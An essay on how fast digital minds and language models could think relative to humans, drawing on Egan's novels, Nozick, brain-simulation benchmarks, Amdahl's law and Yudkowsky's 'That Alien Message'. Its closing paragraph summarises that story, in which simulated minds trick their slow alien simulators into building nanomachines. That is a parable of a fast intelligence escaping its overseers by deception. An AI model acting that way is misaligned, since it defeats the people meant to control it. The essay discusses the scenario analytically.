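The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan has imagined virtual people who think more slowly than humans and others who think much faster. His novels are useful for checking whether Bostrom's conclusion follows from his premises, although the characters' choices aren't evidence of what real emulations would do.

In *Permutation City* (1994), set in the mid-twenty-first century, some people have become "Copies", emulations that live in virtual environments. The best computers can run a Copy at only a seventeenth of human speed, so k is about 0.06 and a Copy experiences about 85 minutes per clock day. To a Copy watching the outside world, a cup dropped from one metre would hit the floor in less time than a single frame of a film lasts.

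Material objects are too fast for Copies, which is the opposite of the problem Bostrom describes, but Copies live in virtual worlds anyway. Many of them are rich people who were dying, and a virtual world gives them a comfortable life at their own pace. So minds can have good reasons to live in a virtual world other than avoiding the wait for slow objects. If real emulations live in one, that alone won't show that Bostrom was right about why.

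The price of computing also matters a great deal in the novel. Copies buy computing on a global market, where they compete with other users such as weather forecasters. Rich Copies own their computers through trust funds. Poor ones move around the world to wherever computing is cheapest, run even more slowly, and stop altogether when they can't pay. A Copy who runs very slowly can't hold down a job, so it can't earn the money to speed up. A digital object can respond at the mind's pace only if someone pays for the computing that runs both.

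Some Copies that run at different speeds meet at "Slow Clubs", where everyone agrees to run at the speed of the slowest person present. If the slowest member ran at one five-hundredth of human speed, a three-hour evening would take two months of real time. A Copy that usually ran at the top speed would give up 88 hours of subjective life to attend.

Others, called Witnesses, spend their time watching world events race past and have little time left for other Copies. Members of a third group, Solipsist Nation, also find the outside world too fast, but they reject it completely and redesign both their surroundings and their own minds to suit themselves.

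### *Diaspora*

*Diaspora* (1997) opens in the year 2975, when most people are software. These "citizens" live in communities called polises and can think roughly 800 times faster than a human. Another group, the gleisners, are also software, but they live in humanoid robot bodies and run at human speed. They consider this important because they think the citizens have become too remote from the physical world.

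The first chapter, which Egan (1997) published separately as *Orphanogenesis*, follows a newly created mind as it explores the network. The polis library's recordings of lions fascinate it. Then it finds live pictures from a drone approaching some lions in East Africa, but they seem "intractably frozen", and it moves on after a few subjective seconds. The reaction is realistic, because at k = 800 a lion walking at one metre a second covers just over a millimetre per subjective second.

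The recordings suggest a compromise that Bostrom's argument leaves out. Filming ten minutes of lions takes five and a half subjective days, but the citizens can then watch the film at normal speed. They can enjoy the material world this way as long as they don't need to affect it.

Later in the chapter, several citizens gather to watch the gleisners nudge an asteroid off a course that might have hit the Earth in 300,000 years, or 240 million subjective years for the citizens. Their own polis lies 200 metres under the Siberian tundra and, as one of them remarks, has backups all over the solar system. They are evidently still interested in the outside world, even though it responds very slowly and, in this case, hardly threatens them.

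In *Diaspora*, some polises have charters that encourage life in simulated worlds, while others try to stay in touch with the physical one (Yee, 2000). Their citizens have much the same technology and face the same delays, so speed doesn't explain why they disagree. All three of Bostrom's premises can be true of a society in which many people still care more about the physical world than about simulated ones.

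The plot gives them a reason to. Two neutron stars collide and send a burst of radiation that will reach the Earth in four days, almost nine subjective years for the citizens. That is plenty of time to think, but to warn the remaining biological humans, two citizens have to go to Earth and argue with them at human speed. The burst destroys the atmosphere. The polises survive because their hardware can withstand radiation. One of the two then moves to a polis that studies the physical universe, since existing physics had failed to predict the collision. The other adopts a set of beliefs that stops him caring about the physical world at all. (Egan's citizens mostly have no gender, and the novel calls this character "ve".)

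### Pausing instead of waiting

A fast mind can pause while a slow object responds, so the wait of kt seconds applies only if the mind keeps running. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among the advantages of digital intelligence that digital computers can speed up, slow down or halt for as long as necessary.

Suppose a mind at k = 10,000 uses a robot to repair a cooling fan, and the job takes 1,000 movements of 0.2 seconds each. If the mind stays awake throughout, the job takes 23 subjective days. If it suspends itself during each movement and thinks for one subjective second before the next, the job seems to take 17 minutes.

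The ability to pause is a strong objection to the idea that boredom would drive fast minds out of the material world. But a mind that paused would fall behind everyone who kept running. Its friends would live through 23 days during the repair. A group of friends could agree to pause together, like the members of a Slow Club, but a business with fast competitors would find that harder. If minds can pause, Bostrom's argument depends on their need to keep up with others rather than on their impatience.

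A digital mind might also change how it feels about waiting. In *Diaspora*, most travellers on the long voyages between stars suspend themselves, but one group stays awake the whole way after altering their minds to take constant joy in the universe around them. Bostrom's argument is much weaker for minds that can remove the human preference for prompt responses.

### Caring about what happens outside

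A surgeon who runs at 10,000 times human speed could practise on virtual patients without delays, but this would not cure any real ones. A virtual world's prompt responses are convenient, but they don't give someone whose goals concern the material world a reason to leave it.

Bostrom's argument still holds despite this objection if it is only about the methods a fast mind would use. The surgeon could rehearse in a virtual theatre, design better instruments there and write instructions for a robot, all at full speed, and then wait for the operation itself. Bostrom mentions working in the information economy, whose products can have large effects outside the virtual world. Fast minds could prefer to work this way and still care about those effects.

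### Power, hardware and safety

A virtual world also depends on the physical one to run. Genewein and colleagues write that the "insiders" in Hutter's society of software people would remain tied to the physical world because they would want ever more computing to support more minds and richer simulations.

Some of what they call a desire is plainly a need. Even a society that never wanted to grow would need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If its hardware were as efficient as a human brain, which uses 20 watts, a thousand minds at k = 10,000 would draw 200 megawatts.

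The desire to grow may also be hard to avoid. Hutter argues that a virtual society will soon use up whatever computing it has. Minds that want more computing will tend to get more and make more copies of themselves, until most of the population competes for resources. He expects such a world to be neither heaven nor hell. The argument assumes that minds can multiply freely, and Hutter allows that a strong world government might prevent the competition, though with a great loss of privacy and freedom. Without such a government, minds that ignored the outside world would probably lose their share of its computers to minds that didn't.

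Speed helps with some outside dangers. If the power failed and the batteries lasted ten minutes, minds at k = 10,000 would have 69 subjective days to save their work and agree on what to shut down. A day's warning of a flood would give them 27 subjective years to plan. But they couldn't build a wall any faster than their robots could move, so the machine room might still flood.

Backups would make such disasters less final. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people in this society might lose almost nothing by dying, since they could be restored from perfect copies. But the copy has to be stored where the flood can't reach it, and someone outside has to have hardware ready to run it and be willing to switch it on. In *Permutation City*, Copies have no legal rights, so even the rich ones can't safely ignore outside politics.

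In the same novel, a man offers rich Copies a place in a computer that will never slow down or shut off. His plan relies on the theory that every mathematically consistent world exists, so that a world started on an ordinary computer will carry on after someone turns the computer off. The plan works in the story, at least for about seven thousand subjective years, but nobody has any reason to expect this of a real computer.

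### The experience machine

Even if a virtual life were quick, cheap and safe, it might still be worse than a physical one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes in their brain, without knowing it, and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

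Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone floating in its tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would limit us to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

Most of this doesn't apply to the virtual world Bostrom has in mind. If a fast mind writes a novel there, the novel exists and others can read it. Its friends are real minds with plans of their own, and it can treat them well or badly. It also knows that its world is virtual. The complaint about man-made reality does apply, because somebody would have programmed everything around the mind, down to the weather, or written the program that generated it.

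Several experiments have asked people whether they would use Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), put a version of the question to students, and 84 per cent rejected the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018), found that 29 per cent would accept the machine but 53 per cent would take a pill with similar effects. The tank and electrodes, as well as the loss of reality, seem to put people off.

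Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them they were prisoners outside, 87 per cent chose to stay, and when he told them they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to stay.

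Neither a desire for reality nor a desire for pleasant experiences explains these answers alone, since the first would have led nearly everyone to leave and the second would have led many more to choose the artist's life. Much of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to come from attachment to the life one already has. Still, about half chose an unknown real life over a familiar false one, so reality also seems to matter to many people. The samples were small and the students were only imagining the choice, but De Brigard's question is closer than Nozick's to the position of an emulation that has spent most of its subjective life in a virtual world.

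### Are virtual objects real?

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, so a virtual world is not an illusion. These objects can affect each other and people, and they continue to exist when nobody is looking. Someone who sees a virtual tree and knows it is digital rather than biological isn't mistaken about what they see.

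Some things are as good in virtual form as in any other. A virtual calculator really calculates and a conversation in virtual reality is a real conversation, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. A fast mind that loved music, mathematics and its friends would give up very little by moving to a virtual world, but one that loved animals would lose a great deal, unless programmers could create virtual animals with minds.

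Chalmers's argument is convincing against the charge that virtual life is fake. It doesn't fully address Nozick's wish for something deeper than a man-made world, because a thing can be real and still be man-made. Whether being man-made matters is a question of values. Plenty of people live contentedly in cities where almost everything they see is man-made, but they can leave for the countryside.

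In *The Virtual Society* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, Rodley builds on Chalmers to argue that fully immersive virtual societies could be good for their citizens even if the citizens know their world is simulated. Such a society is closer to Bostrom's case than Nozick's tank is, because its citizens are neither deceived nor alone.

Speed also weakens a common worry about virtual life, that it takes people away from those who need them outside. An emulated mother running at k = 10,000 could say goodbye to her human children at nine in the morning, live ten subjective years in a virtual world and be back before six that evening. The separation would feel much longer to her than to the children.

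## How fast brain simulations and language models run today

One machine has run artificial neurons 10,000 times faster than real ones, the speedup Bostrom uses in his falling teacup example, but it ran fewer than 8,000 of them. A simulation with as many neurons as a human brain ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

The table gives each speed as simulated time divided by clock time, so a network at speed 20 simulates 20 seconds of neural activity in one second. For a faithful emulation of a person, this ratio would be the speed-up factor, k.

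| Network | Neurons | Connections | Hardware | Speed (life = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced cortical microcircuit | 7,712 | 2.4 million | BrainScaleS-1, an analogue wafer | 10,000 |
| Any network that fits on the chip | 512 | 131,000 | One BrainScaleS-2 analogue chip | About 1,000 |
| Full cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 35 rewirable chips | 20 |
| Fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 15 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 19 when quiet, 0.17 when busy |
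| Fruit-fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million | One rewirable chip | 1.15 |
| Parts of macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics cards | 0.07 |
| Mouse cortex | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | 0.03 |
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K supercomputer | 0.002 |
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics cards | 0.008 to 0.015 |

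All of these networks except the mouse cortex use point neurons, which add up their inputs in one place and fire when the total crosses a threshold. The mouse simulation divides each neuron into a tree of connected compartments, which takes more computation.

### Networks that run faster than life

The standard speed test for brain simulations is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares the machines that have run it. In 2014, one simulated second took several minutes. A purpose-built computer called SpiNNaker reached real-time speed in 2019, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that can be rewired, reached 20 times that speed. A single gaming graphics card reached nearly four times real-time speed. Senk and colleagues think newer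 chips could reach 100 times.

The 35-chip cluster used 0.048 microjoules for each signal that crossed a synapse, 60,000 to 2.5 million times as much as the brain uses. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and each carries one signal a second, simulating it at the cluster's efficiency would take 4.8 megawatts at life speed and 4.8 gigawatts at k = 1,000, compared with the 20 watts the brain uses.

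The BrainScaleS machines avoid most of the arithmetic by using a small electrical circuit for each neuron. The circuit's voltage follows roughly the same equation as the voltage across a real neuron's membrane, but changes thousands of times faster. The circuits all run at once, so the speed doesn't depend on the size of the network, as long as the network fits on the machine.

*Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of the microcircuit, which had to be shrunk to a tenth of its size to fit on BrainScaleS-1. The hardware simulated a year of activity in 53 minutes, and at the end the neurons were firing much as they had at the start. The model's connections can't change, so the network couldn't learn anything during that year. A year of living changes a person, so a year of neural firing is not enough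 for a year of subjective time.

Short runs on BrainScaleS-1 are no faster than real time. Adjusting the network and running it for ten simulated seconds takes about ten real seconds, nearly all of which is spent on preparation.

A fast network can also detect physical events that are too brief for slower ones. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) describes a BrainScaleS-2 chip that locates a sound by comparing the signals at two ears. Sound reaches a person's far ear up to about 0.6 milliseconds after the near one, which is equivalent to 0.6 seconds for a network running a thousand times faster than a biological brain.

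### Flies, mice and humans

Researchers can now simulate the wiring diagram of an entire fly brain, as well as patches of tissue like the microcircuit. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) used 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed to exchange brief signals like those of neurons. They stimulated about 20 of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, and only about 0.3 per cent of the network became active. The chips simulated one second of fly time in 54 milliseconds.

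Wang and colleagues then made every neuron fire at a set average rate. The simulation ran at about real time when neurons fired five times a second, but almost six times slower than real time when they fired 40 times a second. An emulation on chips like these would slow down whenever more of its neurons were active, so its k would not be fixed.

In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted a larger fly network, including the nerve cord, on one inexpensive chip. The chip simulates 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average. Showing the network a plain white image activates more of it and raises the time to 108 milliseconds, slightly slower than real time.

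Mammal simulations are slower still. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues modelled a square-millimetre patch of each of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex. With one graphics card for each area, the model ran about 15 times slower than real time.

Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications built the mouse simulation with the Allen Institute in Seattle. It covers the whole cortex and has 86 connected regions, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each simulated second takes up to 32 seconds to run, so a simulated day would take up to about a month.

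The two human simulations in the table come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The larger one would have to run at least 65,000 times faster to match Hanson's typical em. It has the right number of neurons, but its wiring is largely a guess. The brain scans its builders used showed the density of neurons in each small block of tissue and the likelihood of connections between blocks, but not which neuron connects to which.

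### Why larger networks run slower

Most digital simulations advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In each step, the computer updates every neuron, finds the ones that fired, sends their signals to the neurons they connect to, and adds those signals to the receiving neurons' inputs.

The steps must run one after another, which limits the speed of even a small network. The computer has 100 microseconds for each step at life speed, but only 1 microsecond at 100 times life speed. Senk and colleagues note that starting a task on a graphics card takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one popular simulator starts four tasks per step. Starting tasks therefore takes at least 10 microseconds per step, so the simulator can't exceed about ten times life speed, however few neurons the network has.

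Longer time steps make the simulation faster but its timing less accurate. With steps of one millisecond, Wang and colleagues ran the quiet fly brain 81 times faster than real time instead of 19, but they had to round the 1.8-millisecond delay between neurons to two milliseconds.

Adding neurons increases memory traffic. In Ye's fly network, the neurons' states would normally take 41 bits each, or 6.83 million bits in total, but the chip's fast internal memory holds only 6.27 million. Keeping the states in external memory would mean moving about 17 gigabytes a second, nearly seven times what the link to that memory can carry. Ye made the network fit by compressing each neuron's state to 24 bits. Some neurons have more than 11,000 outgoing connections, so Ye's design also stores one record for each firing instead of one for each connection, which cuts external memory traffic by more than half.

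A network too big for one chip also has to send signals between chips. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between linked chips. At a thousand times life speed, this is equivalent to a delay of about a millisecond in a biological brain, which is short enough for most neurons. At 10,000 times, it would be equivalent to about ten milliseconds, long enough to disturb the timing of many circuits. The machine can run more slowly to avoid this, just as Hanson's ems could slow down to talk across a city.

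The signals are also hard to send efficiently. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message between the simulation's processes was only 357 bytes long but had to reach about 19,000 destinations. Network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use only about 4 per cent of their capacity. Feng and colleagues bundle messages going the same way and use the natural delay between neurons to send some early.

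A bigger simulated brain doesn't have to run more slowly if the computer grows with it. When Feng and colleagues enlarged the network and the machine together, they kept 91 per cent of the original efficiency. To save memory, their program generates connections from a repeatable sequence of pseudo-random numbers whenever it needs them. That wouldn't work for emulating a particular person, because a person's connections follow no such formula. The emulation would have to store every one.

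Faster processors alone won't solve the problem, because memory and communication between chips are improving more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing power grows 243-fold in ten years, but memory bandwidth grows only about tenfold and bandwidth between chips about fivefold.

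### A wiring diagram is not a mind

The fly simulations reproduce the connections between a fly's neurons and correctly predict some of its responses to taste, but they leave out too much of how a brain works to emulate a fly's mind. Wang and colleagues used the same basic settings for every neuron and kept the strength of each connection fixed. Their simulated brain was silent except when responding to sugar, whereas a living fly's brain is always active.

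In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter account of their findings, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list what a model needs to count as even a minimal brain emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses and a realistic variety of cell types, and it must follow activity at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model that met these conditions could still be inaccurate, so its builders would have to compare it with recordings from a living brain. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, mostly too slowly to detect single firings.

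Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as worms and flies. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 cells. People had fully checked 104 of them when the map was released. Most models also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. The hardware estimates in Zanichelli and colleagues' full report also leave out long-term changes to synapses, so they describe a brain that couldn't form new memories. The Allen Institute says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away.

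### How fast language models write

Language models don't copy a brain, but they can already do much of what a human intellect can. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how they differ from brain emulations with the example of a model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain could look for the memory itself.

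A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. In 2025, large commercial models typically wrote 50 to 200 tokens a second, and some services using specialised chips passed 2,000. The table compares two round figures for model speed with typical human rates.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Model at 100 tokens a second | Model at 2,000 tokens a second |
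|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 240 | 19 times faster | 375 times faster |
| Speaking | 150 | 30 times faster | 600 times faster |
| Typing | 40 | 113 times faster | 2,250 times faster |
| Writing 1,000 finished words in an eight-hour day | 2 | 2,160 times faster | 43,200 times faster |

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Memory traffic limits its speed, much as it limits brain simulations. Suppose a model uses 100 billion stored numbers to produce each token, and each number takes one byte. A graphics card that reads eight terabytes a second can read them all 80 times a second, so it writes at most 80 tokens a second for one user. The card can serve many users with each pass, which increases total output but doesn't speed up any one conversation.

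A language model reads faster than it writes, because all the words are there from the start and it can process many of them at once. At 10,000 tokens a second, it would read a 90,000-word novel in 12 seconds. A person would need more than six hours, so the model would be nearly 1,900 times faster.

These ratios are not speed-up factors in the sense used for emulations. We can measure an emulation's speed by counting the milliseconds of brain activity it simulates each second, but a language model has no simulated clock, and a token doesn't stand for any fixed amount of human thought. The model does roughly as much computing for an obvious next word as for the answer to a difficult problem. Its apparent speed therefore depends on the task and on the person it is compared with, which is why the table's ratios for the same model range from 19 to more than 2,000.

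Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, a 75-word answer takes one second to write. If the model first writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole response takes 61 seconds. A person who already knew the answer could say it in 30 seconds.

Tools slow the work down further. Suppose a programmer spends five hours of an eight-hour job thinking and typing, and three waiting for tests to run. A model that thinks and types 30 times faster finishes that part in ten minutes, but the tests still take three hours, so the whole job goes only 2.5 times faster. Even if the model thought and typed instantly, the job would go less than three times faster. In a laboratory, where growing a batch of cells may take days, how fast a model produces text matters even less.

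### The search for a human baseline

Measuring information instead of words might seem to give a fairer comparison. Zheng and Meister reached their estimate of 10 bits a second, mentioned in the first section, by counting how many possibilities a person chooses between when acting. A fast typist enters about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They got similar figures for other skills. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorises its arrangement in about five and a half seconds. The cube has about 4 × 10^19 arrangements, equal to 65 bits, so the champion takes in about 12 bits a second.

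By the same method, a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits a second, or 37 times the human rate. This measures the speed of output, not the amount of thought behind it. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces only five bits, less than a hundredth of a bit a second, but may be thinking much harder than the typist.

As the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski pointed out in 2025, the estimate also leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A typist also sits upright, breathes and moves ten fingers, constantly correcting for small errors. Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to the task, so the exact path of a finger adds nothing if it hits the right key. This is reasonable for comparing people with language models at writing, but it is a poor baseline for physical skills such as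 catching a teacup, where success depends on the path of the hand. If controlling the body took 1,000 bits a second, a model writing 375 bits a second would put out less information than a typist, even though it writes faster.

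## A thousand years of thought in one working day: what thinking time alone can achieve

In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom writes that an emulation a million times faster than a human could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. This is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is 8 million hours, or 913 years. If the emulation sleeps and takes weekends off like a person, it gets 913 years of ordinary working life. If it thinks without a break, it does as much work as a person working 2,000 hours a year would do in about 4,000 years.

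Bostrom also writes that an emulation at k = 10,000 could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A thesis that takes four years at 2,000 hours a year requires 8,000 hours of work, which the emulation would experience in 48 minutes of clock time.

Both examples assume that the work consists only of thinking and that the mind stays productive throughout. If minds lose their flexibility after two or three subjective centuries, as Hanson expects, an emulation that started work at nine in the morning would lose its flexibility before noon. It could hand the work over to a copy of its younger self, but the copy would have to learn whatever the older one had discovered.

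### Amdahl's law

Most projects also involve some physical work, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that part. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole project. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of the original time and physical work takes up the rest, 1 − p. Thinking k times faster cuts the first share to p/k and leaves the second as it was, so

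total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

Take a ten-year project with nine years of thought and one year of physical work, so that p = 0.9.

| Speed-up factor k | Time spent thinking | Whole project | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 | 11 months | 1.9 years | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 days | 1 year and 3 days | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 4.7 minutes | 1 year and 5 minutes | 9.9999 |

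However large k becomes, the total speed-up never reaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here. A thinker at k = 1,000 already gets nearly all of the benefit, and raising k to a million saves only another three days. A mind at k = 1 million could finish a ten-year project half a million times faster only if the project included no more than about five minutes of physical work.

In the formula, the amount of physical work is fixed, but a fast thinker could use its spare time to reduce it. Suppose the year of physical work consists of ten rounds of experiments, and the thinker plans them well enough to need only three. The project then takes about 110 days, and the total speed-up rises from 10 to 33. How much a fast mind can achieve depends heavily on how many experiments careful thought can replace.

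### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

Amdahl's law also describes what happens when more people join a project, with p as the share of the work that they can divide between them and k as the number of people. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 days of thought, of which 990 can be divided and ten have to happen in order. A thousand people at ordinary speed would take about 11 days, even if they never needed to talk to each other. One person thinking 1,000 times faster would take one day.

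Katja Grace concludes in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The group needs work it can divide, spends more time communicating, and can't finish any single piece of work as quickly. A thousand people form almost half a million pairs, so they can't all keep each other informed.

Work is easy to divide among people when the parts don't depend on each other, such as checking a million possible passwords or searching a library for a quotation, but hard to divide when each step uses the result of the one before. A student can't hand the second year of a physics degree to someone else while still taking the first. A long proof is also hard to divide if nobody can guess the later steps until the earlier ones are done.

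Grace acknowledges that groups have one advantage over a fast mind, since their members often have different knowledge and approaches. Suppose a problem needs an unusual idea, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of ever thinking of it, however long they try. If those chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of ten succeeds, while one person thinking ten times faster still has a one-in-ten chance.

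She replies that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times. At k = 1 million, a five-year degree takes less than three minutes, so a fast mind could train as a biologist, a lawyer and an engineer in less than nine. It would know more, but it might keep the same temperament and blind spots. Several copies that started young and studied different subjects would probably disagree more usefully.

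Science may already have more people than it can use well. A commenter on Grace's summary estimated, from lists of important advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances stayed roughly level. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can't read or even notice most of what others produce.

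Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and the first experiments on it were simple enough for many laboratories to do. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking layers of graphene and boron nitride, placing wires at exact points on the stack and then destroying the material underneath, without leaving a rough surface.

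If the trouble is that nobody has time to read everything, speed solves it, because at k = 1 million a mind that spends an hour on each paper could read a million papers in one clock hour. If the easy discoveries have already been made, a fast mind faces the same difficult experiments as everyone else. The commenters had no data to settle which explanation matters more.

### Speed and quality

At k = 1 million, Vinge's fast dog would live its thousand years in less than nine hours, very probably without reaching a single human insight. A dog can't write anything down or follow an argument, so its thousandth year of thought would not build much on its first.

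Unlike the dog, a person with enough paper can carry out any written procedure, even one they don't understand. In principle, a person could work out a language model's reply by hand. A model that uses 100 billion stored numbers for each token needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications per token. At ten seconds each, one token would take a person 63,000 years. At k = 1 million it would take 23 days, and the person would not know why that token was the right one. So speed can substitute for a different kind of mind, but only very inefficiently.

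Like Vinge, Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. He then asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same answers to the same inputs.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that speed and intelligence are independent. Hutter finds it hard to separate them clearly. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and many environments have deadlines. Two programs that differ only in speed would get the same mark on an exam with no time limit, but in a one-hour exam the faster one might finish while the slower one was still on the second page.

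Speed can also improve the quality of an answer if the program uses the extra time well. A chess position has about 32 legal moves, so a program that examines every possible continuation must do 32 times as much work to look one half-move further ahead. Since 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 is about a million, running the program a million times faster lets it look four half-moves further ahead in the same time, or two moves by each player. That would help it win, but a program that was better at choosing which moves to ignore could gain as much without extra speed.

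In other cases, more speed doesn't help. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that more thinking can't improve. He also notes that some AI methods get better with more computing, while others level off before reaching the best answer.

We might test whether a mind is merely fast by recording its thoughts and playing them back slowly. Hutter suggests that people could understand a fast virtual society this way if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are fairly close to it. A person should be able to follow any hour of a fast emulation's reasoning about as well as a colleague's, but following a whole working day at k = 1 million would take 913 years.

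### Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*

The most ambitious argument for what thought can do with little evidence is Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star every second. People realise the changes form a string of ones and zeros.

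After about a month and a half the flickering stops, leaving 4,194,304 bits. The string almost repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests rows of a picture. After ten years of work, scientists have two main theories. Either the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a grid of cells that change by simple rules. Then a second picture arrives, which fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and rules out the grid. The third picture shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

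Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near the limit of what can be learned from sensory data. One bit of information can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. At that rate, 20 bits could in principle pick out one theory from a million, and even a small picture contains far more than 20 bits. Yudkowsky adds that the laws of physics are fairly simple, and that mathematicians often invent tools before anyone has a use for them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometry that Einstein later needed.

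Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that this is wrong or at least misleading. An observer learns a great deal from the first few frames of a falling apple, but less from each additional one. After 2,000 frames of steady acceleration, the next frame adds almost nothing new. A limit based on counting bits is therefore not very informative when most of the bits are redundant.

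Some of the evidence isn't in the video. Under Newton's law of gravity, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre toward the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller.) One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, a million times as far. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls. To measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with huge lead balls and shut it away from the wind. The relativistic corrections to Newton's account of the apple's fall are smaller than one part in a billion, so a webcam can't show those either.

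Several other theories fit the video just as well. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, which would seem far-fetched to someone who didn't know the Earth existed.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly *likely*. Yudkowsky's words allow a weaker reading, on which the theory would merely be on the list, and this is more plausible than titotal allows. The spaceship is a good example. Einstein started from the idea that, within a small enough space, nobody can distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. A mind that noticed both explanations fit the video would have the same starting point, and a very fast mind would have ages in which to follow it up. It still wouldn't know whether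 the resulting theory was true.

A forum post that reintroduced the story, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, quotes a more modest summary, in which a huge team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even this seems slightly too optimistic. Two frames give two positions of the apple, which is enough to calculate a speed but not an acceleration, unless the blur in each frame shows how fast the apple was moving. A third frame gives the acceleration, and checking that it is constant takes a fourth. At 30 frames a second, though, four frames last only a tenth of a second, so the general idea that people waste most of their data still holds.

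The rest of the story relies less on pure thought. The stars turn out to be messages from slow, rather stupid aliens who run the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, where they read physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. They then send designs to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the contents of some vials, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines. All of this takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up of about 60 billion times.

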